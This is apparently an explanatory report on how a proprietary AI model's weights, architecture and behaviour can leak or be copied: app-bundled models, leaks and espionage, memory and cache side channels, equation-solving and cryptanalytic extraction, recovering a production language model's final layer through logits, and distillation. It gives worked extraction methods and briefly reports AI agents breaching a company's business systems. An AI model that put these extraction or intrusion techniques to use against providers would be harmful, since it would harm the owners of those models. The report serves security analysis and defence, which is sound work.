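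Other motives don't depend on the model making money. Stratechery argues that cheap AI benefits China because China leads in robotics and other physical industries that will use AI, and because free models weaken American laboratories. The House Homeland Security Committee believes the aim is to create dependence, and notes that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

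A company that releases weights on purpose chooses which ones to release. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 and kept its flagship models closed. When weights leak, the company doesn't choose which ones, and they may belong to the model that brings in the most revenue.

### How weights get out by accident or theft

Developers most often expose weights by shipping the model inside an app. An app that recognises a face or reads a bank card offline has to carry its model, so everyone who installs the app receives the weights. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2019) identified 211 such apps among 16,500 popular Android ones. *Mind Your Weights* (2021) examined 46,753 apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning. About 41% of these did not protect their models at all. Fairly simple methods still extracted the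 models from 66% of the apps that used encryption or another protection.

Encrypting a model that ships inside a phone app has limited value because the phone has to decrypt the model before running it. These models are usually small, and the loss may be tolerable if the company earns its money from the app. A provider that wants to charge for each use of a model should keep it on a server.

Companies that share weights with selected outsiders also risk leaks. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Within days, programmers had compressed the smaller models enough to run them on laptops. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed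 version of an older model.

Researchers have also recovered weights from a computer's memory. Frequent access to one row of memory cells can disturb the cells next to it, and the pattern of errors reveals something about the data stored there. In *DeepSteal*, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) ran a program on the same machine as an image classifier and used this effect to recover some of the bits in the classifier's weights. They then trained a substitute, using the recovered bits to narrow the range of values each weight could take. On a standard set of small photographs, the substitutes for one type of network were more than 90% accurate.

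The experiment assumed that the attacker knew the architecture and had up to a tenth of the labelled training data. One of the networks had about 132 million weights, and GLM-5.2 has more than 5,000 times as many. The threat is most relevant to small models on shared machines, and a provider can avoid it by not sharing the machines. Partial recovery through queries is a separate threat that needs no access to the machine.

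For the largest models, ordinary espionage is a greater worry. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff and tampering with suppliers' hardware. It proposes five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable governments. It also advises companies to keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people access them.

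In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections that included a limit on how fast data can leave the systems where its weights are stored. The limit works because weight files are large. At 10 gigabits per second, a 753-gigabyte file could leave in about ten minutes. At 10 megabits per second it would take a week, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit doesn't help if an employee can walk out with the weights on a disk, so it has to be combined with physical security.

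Two security incidents at leading laboratories in October 2026 gave no sign that weights had escaped. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) that an engineer was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign of access to its weights, and the engineer pleaded not guilty. The security company Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, as eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). In both cases, the finding about weights comes from the company itself. The Cathedral case also suggests why it is sensible to keep weights on separate systems, so that access to business systems does not bring an intruder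 closer to the models.

### Why the provider cannot take the weights back

A provider that discovers someone copying its model through queries can close the account, raise the price or return less information. These controls work only on the provider's own servers, which a competitor with the weights no longer uses. Even if a court orders one holder to delete the weights, others may still have them. The House committees point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products, where it is hard to trace.

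A competitor that has the weights can also generate outputs without paying the provider's per-query charges. If it wanted 10 billion tokens of answers to train its own model, buying them from the provider at $50 per million output tokens would cost $500,000, and the provider might notice the unusual traffic. Generating them from the weights, at a serving cost of $4 per million, would cost $40,000, and the provider couldn't detect the queries because they wouldn't pass through its systems.

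The loss therefore depends heavily on when the weights leak. If a model earns a margin of $30 million a month and will be replaced in ten months, a leak now puts up to $300 million at risk, compared with $30 million for a leak in the last month. However, whoever has the weights can keep using them to train other models long after the provider stops selling the original.

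## If competitors know only the architecture

A competitor that knows only a model's architecture can build the network, but the network will produce gibberish until the competitor trains it. If the competitor also had the weights, it could start serving customers as soon as it had the hardware to run the model.

### What a competitor must still supply

The full architecture of a language model can fit on a page. Most of today's language models are Transformers, a type of network that Google researchers published in 2017. Each layer of a simple Transformer has two parts. One, called attention, relates a token to the text before it and uses four tables of d × d numbers, where d is the network's width. The other processes each token on its own and uses two tables of d × 4d numbers. A network of L layers therefore has about

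N = 12 × L × d²

weights. With 80 layers and a width of 8,192, that comes to about 64 billion. The competitor learns how many weights it needs, but not the value of any of them.

A competitor who knows only the architecture does not know how much text the developer used for training, where the text came from or how the developer cleaned it. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of text, or 6 × N × D for N weights and D tokens. If the example model trained on 10 trillion tokens, it would need about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 2.7 million hours, which would cost $5.4 million at $2 an hour. Training the same architecture on 1 trillion tokens would cost a tenth as much and almost certainly produce a worse model.

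Knowing the architecture also doesn't give a competitor people who can manage a long training run. Chips fail, and training sometimes becomes unstable for reasons that engineers have to diagnose while thousands of rented machines sit idle.

A competitor that learns only the architecture saves some of the cost of choosing a design. The saving could be large, since Jagielski and colleagues point out that the search for a design can cost more than the final training run. But developers usually test data and training settings in the same search, so the competitor still has to repeat many of the experiments.

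### Architecture, recipe and other know-how

A company's "algorithms" or "technical secrets" often include its architecture, its training recipe and other know-how. The training recipe is everything the developer does to turn the architecture into a working model: the mixture and order of the training data, the rule for adjusting the weights, and the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning. The other know-how includes which experiments failed and how to keep a large cluster of chips busy.

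A model's architecture and its training recipe can leak separately. The published files of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, for instance, reveal its architecture but not its recipe. A former employee might remember the recipe well but not the exact width of the network.

Anthropic's redactions to a recent METR report give some idea of what a leading laboratory guards. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR, an outside evaluator, study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That evidence concerned the company's research as a whole, not just network design.

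In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the year's Claude models had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this would hurt Anthropic competitively and that laboratories usually keep such figures secret. Rivals learn from the figure mainly how much computing is enough, which could save them from overspending, but it doesn't describe the architecture or the training recipe in any detail.

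When a provider reports that its architecture has leaked, a reviewer should ask what the leaked documents contained, because a diagram of the layers is a much smaller loss than a log of two years of experiments.

### Copying a model of unknown design

Three sets of experiments suggest that keeping a model's architecture secret is a weak defence against copying through queries, at least for small image classifiers. A competitor that copies a model this way has to choose an architecture for its surrogate, so secrecy would be useful if a poor choice ruined the copy.

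In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) trained networks of five depths to recognise handwritten digits. They paired each depth as the target with each depth as the surrogate, which gave 25 pairings.

| Layers | Weights and other parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7,851 |
| 2 | 159,011 |
| 3 | 1,090,171 |
| 4 | 486,011 |
| 5 | 488,571 |

A surrogate at least as deep as the target almost always agreed with it at least as well as a surrogate of the same depth did. Shallower surrogates did worse, and some got worse when trained on more of the target's answers. Juuti and colleagues explain that a simple network cannot reproduce the behaviour of a sufficiently complex one, however many examples it is trained on. They call the deeper networks more complex, but the three-layer network has over twice as many parameters as the five-layer one, so the result doesn't show that a surrogate with more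 parameters is a safer choice.

In the same grid, knowing the architecture helped with reconnaissance even where it added little to a commercial copy. A copier who wants to fool the target alters images until the surrogate misclassifies them, then tries them on the target. Using a surrogate whose architecture differed from the target's lowered the success rate in 19 of the 20 mismatched pairings, and in 11 of them it cut the rate by more than half.

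Juuti and colleagues also tested whether it helps a copier to know two of the target's training settings: the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the number of passes through the data. Copiers who searched for settings that suited the answers they had collected did as well as those who used the target's settings, or better. This makes sense because the best settings depend on the data, and a copier's data differ from the provider's.

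*ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) assumed that the copier had no real images. Its method generated artificial images, submitted them to the target for classification, trained the surrogate on the outputs and used the improved surrogate to generate better images. The paper tested this with two versions of a standard design, ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34, on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles.

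| Target | Images | Target's accuracy | Copy with the same design | Copy with the other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | House numbers | 95.40% | 93.97% | 94.64% |
| ResNet-34 | House numbers | 95.94% | 93.19% | 94.03% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 91.12% | 84.60% | 82.54% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 91.93% | 80.79% | 62.73% |

The only large loss came when the smaller network, ResNet-18, copied the larger one on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 can handle the task, since the ResNet-18 target was right on 91% of the same test pictures, but it had trouble learning from the larger network's answers to artificial images. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a copier can avoid the problem by choosing a large surrogate. The CIFAR-10 attack also used around 750 million queries, so their copiers could tolerate some waste.

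Lee, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices*, tested copying with only 20,000 queries. The targets were two older designs, VGG16 and VGG19, trained to recognise indoor scenes or everyday objects. Copies of VGG19 that used the same design kept 90% of its accuracy on indoor scenes and 93% on objects. Copies that used ResNet-101, a deeper network of a different family, kept 90% and 94%, while those that used the smaller VGG16 kept only 83% and 86%. When VGG16 was the target, copies that used ResNet-101 did as well as copies that used VGG16.

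The size of the input images mattered much more. Lee and colleagues tested copies of a model that recognised bird species from images of 64 by 64 pixels. A copy that also worked at 64 by 64 kept 88% of the target's accuracy, while one with the same number of layers but images of 32 by 32 kept 15% at best. A provider that resizes images on its own servers need not tell customers the final size, and hiding it may protect the model better than hiding the number of layers.

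All of these models were small. Lee and colleagues' largest target had fewer than 150 million weights. The results probably carry over to language models in one respect, because someone copying one usually starts from a capable published model and trains it further on the target's answers, which are plain text that a network of any design can learn from. However, a copier who wants to match the target's log-probabilities token by token needs a model with the same vocabulary, or a way to translate between the two vocabularies. Vocabulary matters here in much the same way as image size did in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

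### When the design is most of the value

Losing the architecture may do significant harm to a company whose advantage is efficiency, even though it has so far looked like the least damaging part of a model to lose. A design that needs half as much computing is very valuable to anyone who trains or serves large models, and a rival can use it without copying the model.

Serving costs are the clearest example. While a language model writes, its attention layers store data about every earlier token in the server's memory. Suppose the 80-layer model above has 64 units, called heads, in each attention layer, and each head stores 256 numbers per token at two bytes each. That takes 2.6 megabytes per token, or 26 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. If every eight heads share one set of stored numbers, the conversation needs only 3.3 gigabytes, and a server with room for ten such conversations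 can hold eighty. This design, called grouped-query attention, is public, but a company that had found it first and kept it secret could have charged less than its competitors.

There is also good evidence that ideas of this broad kind have driven progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably in part because researchers need it to find and test those algorithms.

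Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the rate of improvement. They combine scores from many tests into one measure of capability, C, and relate it to the computing used in training, F:

C = k × ln F + b

The number b is higher for models that are more capable for the same amount of computing. Among leading models it rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168 over three families of Meta's Llama models. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. At that rate, a result that costs $300 million in computing today would cost $50 million in a year, and a rival that learned next year's methods now could save $250 million.

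The estimate is rough, since the annual factor could be from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama family supplies k. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025, by tracking the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that much of the effect comes from two models whose training was unusually wasteful, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3.

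More importantly for a provider, none of these figures measures architecture alone. Kaplan's "algorithms" include training methods, Ho and colleagues' b also rises when developers find better data, and MIRI's estimate includes the training that follows pretraining. A provider that valued a leaked network diagram at a sixfold saving would overstate its value by counting gains from data and training methods too.

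*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much individual improvements reduced the computing that language models need to match older methods. An earlier study had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without individual improvements, extrapolated to larger ones, and could account for a gain of 3,360-fold. Replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with early Transformers contributed 352-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which belongs to the recipe, contributed 3.7-fold. Everything else they counted together contributed only about 2.6-fold.

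Architecture was therefore by far the largest source of progress over that period, but most of the gain came from a design that Google published. Most of the other changes tested saved less than half the computing. The savings also overlapped. One group of changes would have given a 21.7-fold gain if each had kept its separate effect, but together they gave a 7.9-fold gain. A provider that values its design secrets separately and adds up the results will probably overstate the total.

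Even a small improvement can be worth protecting, though. A design that needs a third less computing cuts the cost of a $300 million training run to $200 million. Because laboratories now publish less about their best models, a study of methods published up to 2023 may miss the designs that matter most in 2026.

How much a rival gains also depends on its size. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold for weak models to 29-fold for stronger ones, and they extrapolate to about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's large models. A start-up with a few dozen chips might gain little from a design that would save a large cloud company a lot of money. After a leak, the provider keeps its own lower costs but can no longer use them to undercut rivals who lacked the method. It would have lost that advantage anyway once someone else found or published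 the method.

### How an architecture becomes known

Companies have deliberately disclosed many architectures, in papers or along with published weights. Lee and colleagues observe that most designs were public until recently, and that the rising cost of training gives companies a reason to stop publishing them. Employees who move to a competitor also take knowledge with them, and trade secret law limits their use of only some of it. These employees are potentially the most damaging source because they may know the training recipe and the failed experiments as well as the design.

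Outsiders can also infer parts of a design from the way a model runs. *AIRAVATA* (Duddu and Rao, 2019) sorts the methods by the access they require. A remote customer can measure how long answers take to help estimate a network's depth, since deeper networks usually take longer. The customer can also use patterns in the answers. In one approach, researchers train many models of known design, record their answers to the same inputs, and train another model to predict the design from those answers. Researchers have also recovered the network width of hosted language models from log-probabilities.

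Someone with access to the machine can learn more. The power a chip draws varies with the calculation it is doing, and the order in which a program reads memory reflects the order and size of the layers. Programs on one processor may also share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. One program can time its access to the cache to tell which routines another has just run.

Lee and colleagues used the shared cache to count the repetitions of a matrix calculation in an image model's first layer. From the count they inferred that the model took images 129 pixels wide, when the true width was 128. Their copying program ran on the same processor as the target, which is plausible on a phone or a shared server but not for an ordinary customer of a hosted service. To protect the image size, they suggest adding dummy rows and columns to the first layer's calculation, which misleads anyone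 who counts the repetitions but adds some computation. Not sharing the machines is a simpler remedy, as it is for Rakin and colleagues' attack on computer memory.

These measurements reveal the network's shape and very little about its training. A provider of a standard Transformer can reasonably spend little on hiding that shape from competitors. Stronger protection is easier to justify when the design is new and saves money, or when knowing the architecture would make another attack easier.

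### What the architecture makes possible

A rival that knows the architecture can roughly estimate the provider's serving cost from the size of the network, because producing one token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses. Subtracting that cost from the provider's public price gives the margin, which helps the rival judge how far it could undercut. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so the rival needs to know how many are used as well as the total.

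Knowing the architecture also makes it easier to find inputs that the target model misclassifies, as the digit experiments showed. Rakin and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the architecture when they recovered parts of a model's weights from computer memory.

Knowing the architecture matters most to someone who wants the exact weights and can only send queries. Each answer gives the copier an equation in which the weights are the unknowns, and the architecture determines its form. The spam filter has three unknowns, but a copier who doesn't know its formula can't tell whether there are three or three million. Yuan and colleagues note that Tramèr and colleagues' method of solving for a model's parameters requires exact knowledge of the architecture, and most later work on exact recovery also assumes the architecture is known. If a small model returns precise scores, a leaked architecture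 can therefore be all a copier still needs to recover the weights.

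## If competitors see only outputs: recovering the model's parameters

A model's weights and input determine its output, so every output gives a customer some information about the weights. Whether a competitor can calculate the weights depends mainly on how the model combines them and how precisely the service reports the output. For some simple models, a few dozen outputs are enough to calculate every weight. Researchers have recovered one layer from commercial language models.

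### Solving for the weights of a simple model

The spam filter described earlier reports p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is its weighted sum. Anyone who sees p can recover z, because

ln(p / (1 − p)) = z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The competitor chose x₁ and x₂ and has calculated the left-hand side, so this is a linear equation in three unknowns. Three queries that give independent equations are enough to solve for them.

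| Message sent | Score returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links, from a stranger | 0.2689 | −1.0 | b = −1.0 |
| One link, from a stranger | 0.4502 | −0.2 | w₁ + b = −0.2 |
| No links, from someone the recipient has written to | 0.0474 | −3.0 | w₂ + b = −3.0 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives the filter's exact weights, w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = −2. Rounding the scores to two decimal places would still give estimates of 0.79, −1.95 and −0.99. The messages have to differ in the right ways, since three messages from strangers would never reveal w₂.

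A logistic regression with d features has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 independent queries determine them all. Tramèr and colleagues copied models trained on a range of public data sets this way. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The number of unknowns doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so a model with 40 features has 41 unknowns even if it was trained on ten million customer records.

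They also trained models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, then copied those models. Again, the copies matched the originals on every input tested.

| Service | Model | Trained on | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
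| BigML | Decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The digit model has a separate set of weights for each of ten digits. Each set has 64 feature weights and a bias term, which makes 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns. The researchers sent one query per unknown, for seven cents in total. The census model took longer because Amazon sorted numbers such as age into ranges before passing them to the model, so the researchers first had to find the edges of the ranges.

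If the spam filter returned only labels, all three messages in the example would come back as "not spam", which would tell a competitor very little. The competitor would have to find the points where the label changes, which are between one and two links for strangers and between three and four for known contacts. Even knowing those points exactly would not determine the weights, because doubling all three weights leaves every label the same. But it would be enough to reproduce the labels, which may be all that customers pay for.

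For linear models with two classes, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to recover the parameters precisely from labels alone, 50 times as many as with scores. A less exact method took 827 queries and produced copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of tested inputs. Models with several classes and small neural networks needed up to 100 times as many queries as with scores. Withholding scores therefore increases the number of queries needed to copy simple models but does not prevent copying.

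Equation solving is less reliable when a model has a hidden layer, a layer of units between the input and the output, because the equations are no longer linear and a program searching for a solution may return a wrong one. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknown parameters. The copy agreed with the target on 98.7% of test data with one query per parameter, and on 99.96% with five.

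An imperfect copy of a model can still do harm. Researchers copied a face-recognition model with 412,160 unknown parameters using only a tenth as many queries, then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in the training data. Reconstructing the faces directly through the service would have taken about 800,000 queries, or 20 times as many.

### Why decision trees need a different method

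A decision tree uses a series of tests to assign each input to one of a fixed number of endpoints, called leaves, each with its own label and score. Suppose a lender's tree rejects everyone who earns less than $30,000, with a score of 0.91. Applicants who earn $12,000 and $29,000 get the same answer because the tree does not calculate the score from a weighted sum, so no equation will reveal the threshold.

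Tramèr and colleagues used the label and score to identify which leaf of the decision tree an input had reached. They changed one feature at a time, and a different label or score meant that the input had crossed a threshold. If each query halves the interval containing the threshold, ten queries narrow a range of $100,000 to about $100.

The method can miss a threshold when the leaves on both sides have the same tag. The steak survey tree had 193 leaves but only 28 different tags, and the first copy agreed with it on 92% of test data. BigML also accepted incomplete inputs, and its answers showed which feature the tree would have tested next, so an attacker could start with an empty input, learn the first test, and work down from there. This version copied the steak tree perfectly. On a tree with 318 leaves trained on tax records, it reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

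BigML presumably accepted incomplete inputs to help customers with missing data. A reviewer who examined only the service's outputs would have missed this feature, which made copying easiest.

### Finding where a neural network bends

A more exact method works on networks built from ReLU units. Each unit is on when its input is positive. When its input is negative, it is off and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's output changes linearly with its input. When a unit switches, the slope changes by an amount that depends on that unit's weights.

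Take a network with one unit:

f(x, y) = 3 × ReLU(2x + y − 4)

The unit switches on where 2x + y = 4, for example at x = 1 and y = 2. Below that line the output is flat, and above it the output rises six times as fast as x and three times as fast as y. These slopes have the same 2 to 1 ratio as the unit's input weights, and the position of the bend gives the constant, because 2 × 1 + 2 = 4. The copier cannot separate the 3 outside the brackets from the numbers inside, but, as in the earlier ReLU example, this does not change the answers.

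The copier also has to find out which side of the bend the unit is active on. A unit that computes ReLU(4 − 2x − y) is active on the opposite side but bends in the same place and by the same amount, and later steps can compensate for the difference. A layer of n units has 2ⁿ combinations of sides, which is about a thousand for ten units and more than a million billion for fifty. Trying every combination therefore soon becomes impractical.

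Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, turned the idea into a working method. They recover the first layer, calculate its outputs themselves, and then treat the second layer as if it were the first. They compare the task to breaking a cipher, with the weights as the secret key. It would be surprising if neural networks were secure against this, because they are designed for accuracy, and cryptographers needed decades to learn how to design ciphers that withstand chosen inputs.

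The largest network recovered in "Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" was a digit recogniser with one hidden layer and 100,480 parameters. The attack took under an hour and about 3 million queries, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. The deepest network recovered had three hidden layers and only 1,110 parameters.

Few commercial services meet the method's assumptions. Like *Navigating the Deep*, it requires a known architecture, unrestricted inputs and raw output computed in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. The copier needs this precision to measure a slope by comparing the outputs for two almost identical inputs, because rounding can erase the difference between those outputs.

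### Deeper networks and labels alone

Later researchers have tried to recover deeper networks and to use less information. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) found a much faster way to determine which side of each bend a unit is on, and reported recovering a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. But *Navigating the Deep* points out that the experiment started from known absolute values of the weights. In practice, the existing method for finding those values failed beyond the third hidden layer.

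*Navigating the Deep* then carried out the whole process on networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each. For one that classified small colour photographs, this took about 930 million queries and nearly 20 hours. The copy contained 99.9% of the weights that affect the output, but the missing weights affected about 27% of inputs. About 98% of this network's weights are in its first layer, which the researchers recovered completely. The missing weights were therefore in the small later layers, where a gap affects far more inputs than its share of the weights suggests. On a network with 16 units per layer, the process stopped at the seventh layer.

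*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) gave the first method that could in theory recover an equivalent network from labels alone. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) introduced a much faster method and reported recovering nearly a million parameters. But *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) showed that a single unit that is almost always on can block extraction, because the attacker has to observe the unit switching off and the chance of that falls exponentially with depth. The paper proposed inferring such a unit's weights from the layers after it instead.

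Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, note that part of the million-parameter experiment read the target's internal state directly, which no customer could do. Their own method uses only labels throughout. They tested it on four networks that recognise digits or clothing, each with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies gave the same label as the target on more than 98% of random inputs, but the researchers did not measure agreement on real pictures.

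| Complete recovery by | Target | What the copier saw | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 100,480 parameters, one hidden layer | Raw output | 3 million |
| *Navigating the Deep* | About 25,000 parameters, eight hidden layers | Raw output | 930 million |
| Ito and colleagues | About 14,000 parameters, four or six hidden layers | Labels only | 5.3 billion to 106 billion |

At $1,300 per million queries, the price quoted earlier for Amazon's image recognition, even the cheapest of the labels-only recoveries would cost about $7 million. Anyone could train a network the size of the one recovered on a laptop in minutes. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) correctly concludes from results like these that limiting the precision of outputs does not generally prevent exact recovery, but a provider may be satisfied with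 a defence that costs a copier millions of dollars.

Attacks are also becoming less dependent on the copier knowing the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies convolutional networks, a common design for images in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the picture. A unit's weights are zero outside its patch, so once a copier has recovered some weights, the positions of the zeros reveal the size and spacing of the patches. The attack recovered the exact architecture of every network tested, with only a few extra queries. For small image models, keeping the architecture secret is therefore a weak defence against exact recovery as well as against ordinary copying.

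### Recovering one layer of a language model

None of these methods works on a large language model, but the model's last step is simple enough to attack separately. The network condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width, or hidden dimension. It then multiplies that list by a table of weights, W, to produce a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than h. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

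Imagine a tiny model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words. Three different prompts might produce these logits:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| fish | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| bird | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The third column is the sum of the first two. A fourth prompt would also give some mixture of those two columns, because the model calculates all four logits from only two numbers. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent columns it has. An outsider who keeps adding answers and finds that the rank stays at 2 has learned the model's width.

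In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this method to real models. Because of rounding errors, real columns are never perfect mixtures of one another, so the researchers looked for the point at which an extra answer added only noise. They tested the method on six open models of known width. The estimated width was correct to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

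The copier can also use the same matrix of answers, Q, to recover the last layer's weights, W, up to a linear transformation. Each column of Q is W multiplied by the h internal numbers behind that answer, so Q = W × H, where H collects those numbers for all the answers. A standard calculation splits Q into two factors, the first of which is W × G, where G is an unknown invertible h × h matrix. More queries cannot determine G, because a model with weights W × G and internal numbers G⁻¹ × H would give exactly the same answers.

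Commercial services did not return every logit. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, to steer a model's wording. The researchers used both features to bring any token into the top five and so reconstruct the full list of logits. OpenAI gave them permission to test five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
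|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently found the same weakness, and in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* they estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000. They also noted that the leak can help customers, who can use the set of outputs a model can produce as a signature to check whether a provider has quietly changed the model.

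The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights. In LLaMA 65B it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. In the 7-billion-parameter version the share is about 2%.

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the method or make it more expensive. The method had cost about a tenth as much when a customer could see log-probabilities and adjust tokens' scores in the same request. But a copier could also use it by adjusting scores alone, finding how large an adjustment each token needed to become the model's first choice.

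The researchers saw no obvious way to continue to the layer below, because the calculations there are not linear. The methods for small ReLU networks don't help much. They rely on changing the input by a tiny amount, but a language model takes whole tokens. A competitor can replace "cat" with "dog" but cannot try an input a millionth of the way between them. Language models also contain attention and other components that those methods cannot handle, and they are many thousands of times larger than any network recovered so far.

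### What the recovered weights are worth

A competitor can recover an entire logistic regression or decision tree through queries. The copy gives the same answers and runs on any laptop, so the competitor doesn't need the hardware and engineers that a stolen language model would require. Frequent retraining offers little protection, because a competitor with an account can repeat the 41 queries after each update. The provider is better protected if it supplies some of the inputs itself. For example, a lender's formula that depends on a private repayment history is of little use to a competitor who can't look up that history.

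Exact recovery of a small neural network is rarely worth the trouble for a competitor that only wants to sell the same service. The house-number experiment described earlier produced a copy with 94.3% accuracy from 4,000 queries, while exact recovery of the digit recogniser took 3 million queries. Someone who wants to get past a fraud filter or extract private training data has more reason to want the exact weights.

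For a large language model, the commercial loss has so far been slight. A competitor cannot generate text with the last layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it. The width is more useful, as a clue to the model's size. LLaMA 7B, for example, has a width of 4,096, though width alone does not determine a model's size. A competitor with $2,000 would probably gain more by buying the model's answers and training its own model on them.

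## If competitors see only outputs: training a rival on the answers

A competitor can also imitate a model without recovering any of its weights, by training another model on its answers. This works on models of any size, so providers of large language models worry about it more than about exact recovery.

### How a surrogate learns from answers

In published experiments, researchers choose inputs, collect the target's answers, train a surrogate on the pairs, and test it on held-out examples. To copy the service that sorts photographs of goods, a competitor might collect 50,000 unlabelled product photographs and send it each one. If the service returns a probability for every category, training adjusts the surrogate's weights to minimise Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), the same measure of disagreement that someone holding the weights would use. If the service returns only a category, training minimises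 −log q, where q is the probability the surrogate gives to that category.

Training a rival on a target model's answers is ordinary training, except that the target supplies the labels instead of people. It works because many different sets of weights give nearly the same answers to the inputs customers send, and training only has to find one of them. The provider paid for data, labelling and experiments to make its model's answers good, and the copier benefits from that work with each answer it collects.

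The copier usually builds the surrogate from a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on a large general collection of images or text. A pretrained image model can already recognize wheels, fur and lettering, so the copier needs the target's answers only to teach it which categories the provider uses and where the boundaries between them lie.

With a language model, the inputs are prompts, and the surrogate learns to predict each token of the target's answer from the tokens before it. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that developers want such answers because the volume of high-quality data is a major factor in how advanced a model becomes, and an existing model can generate large amounts of it automatically.

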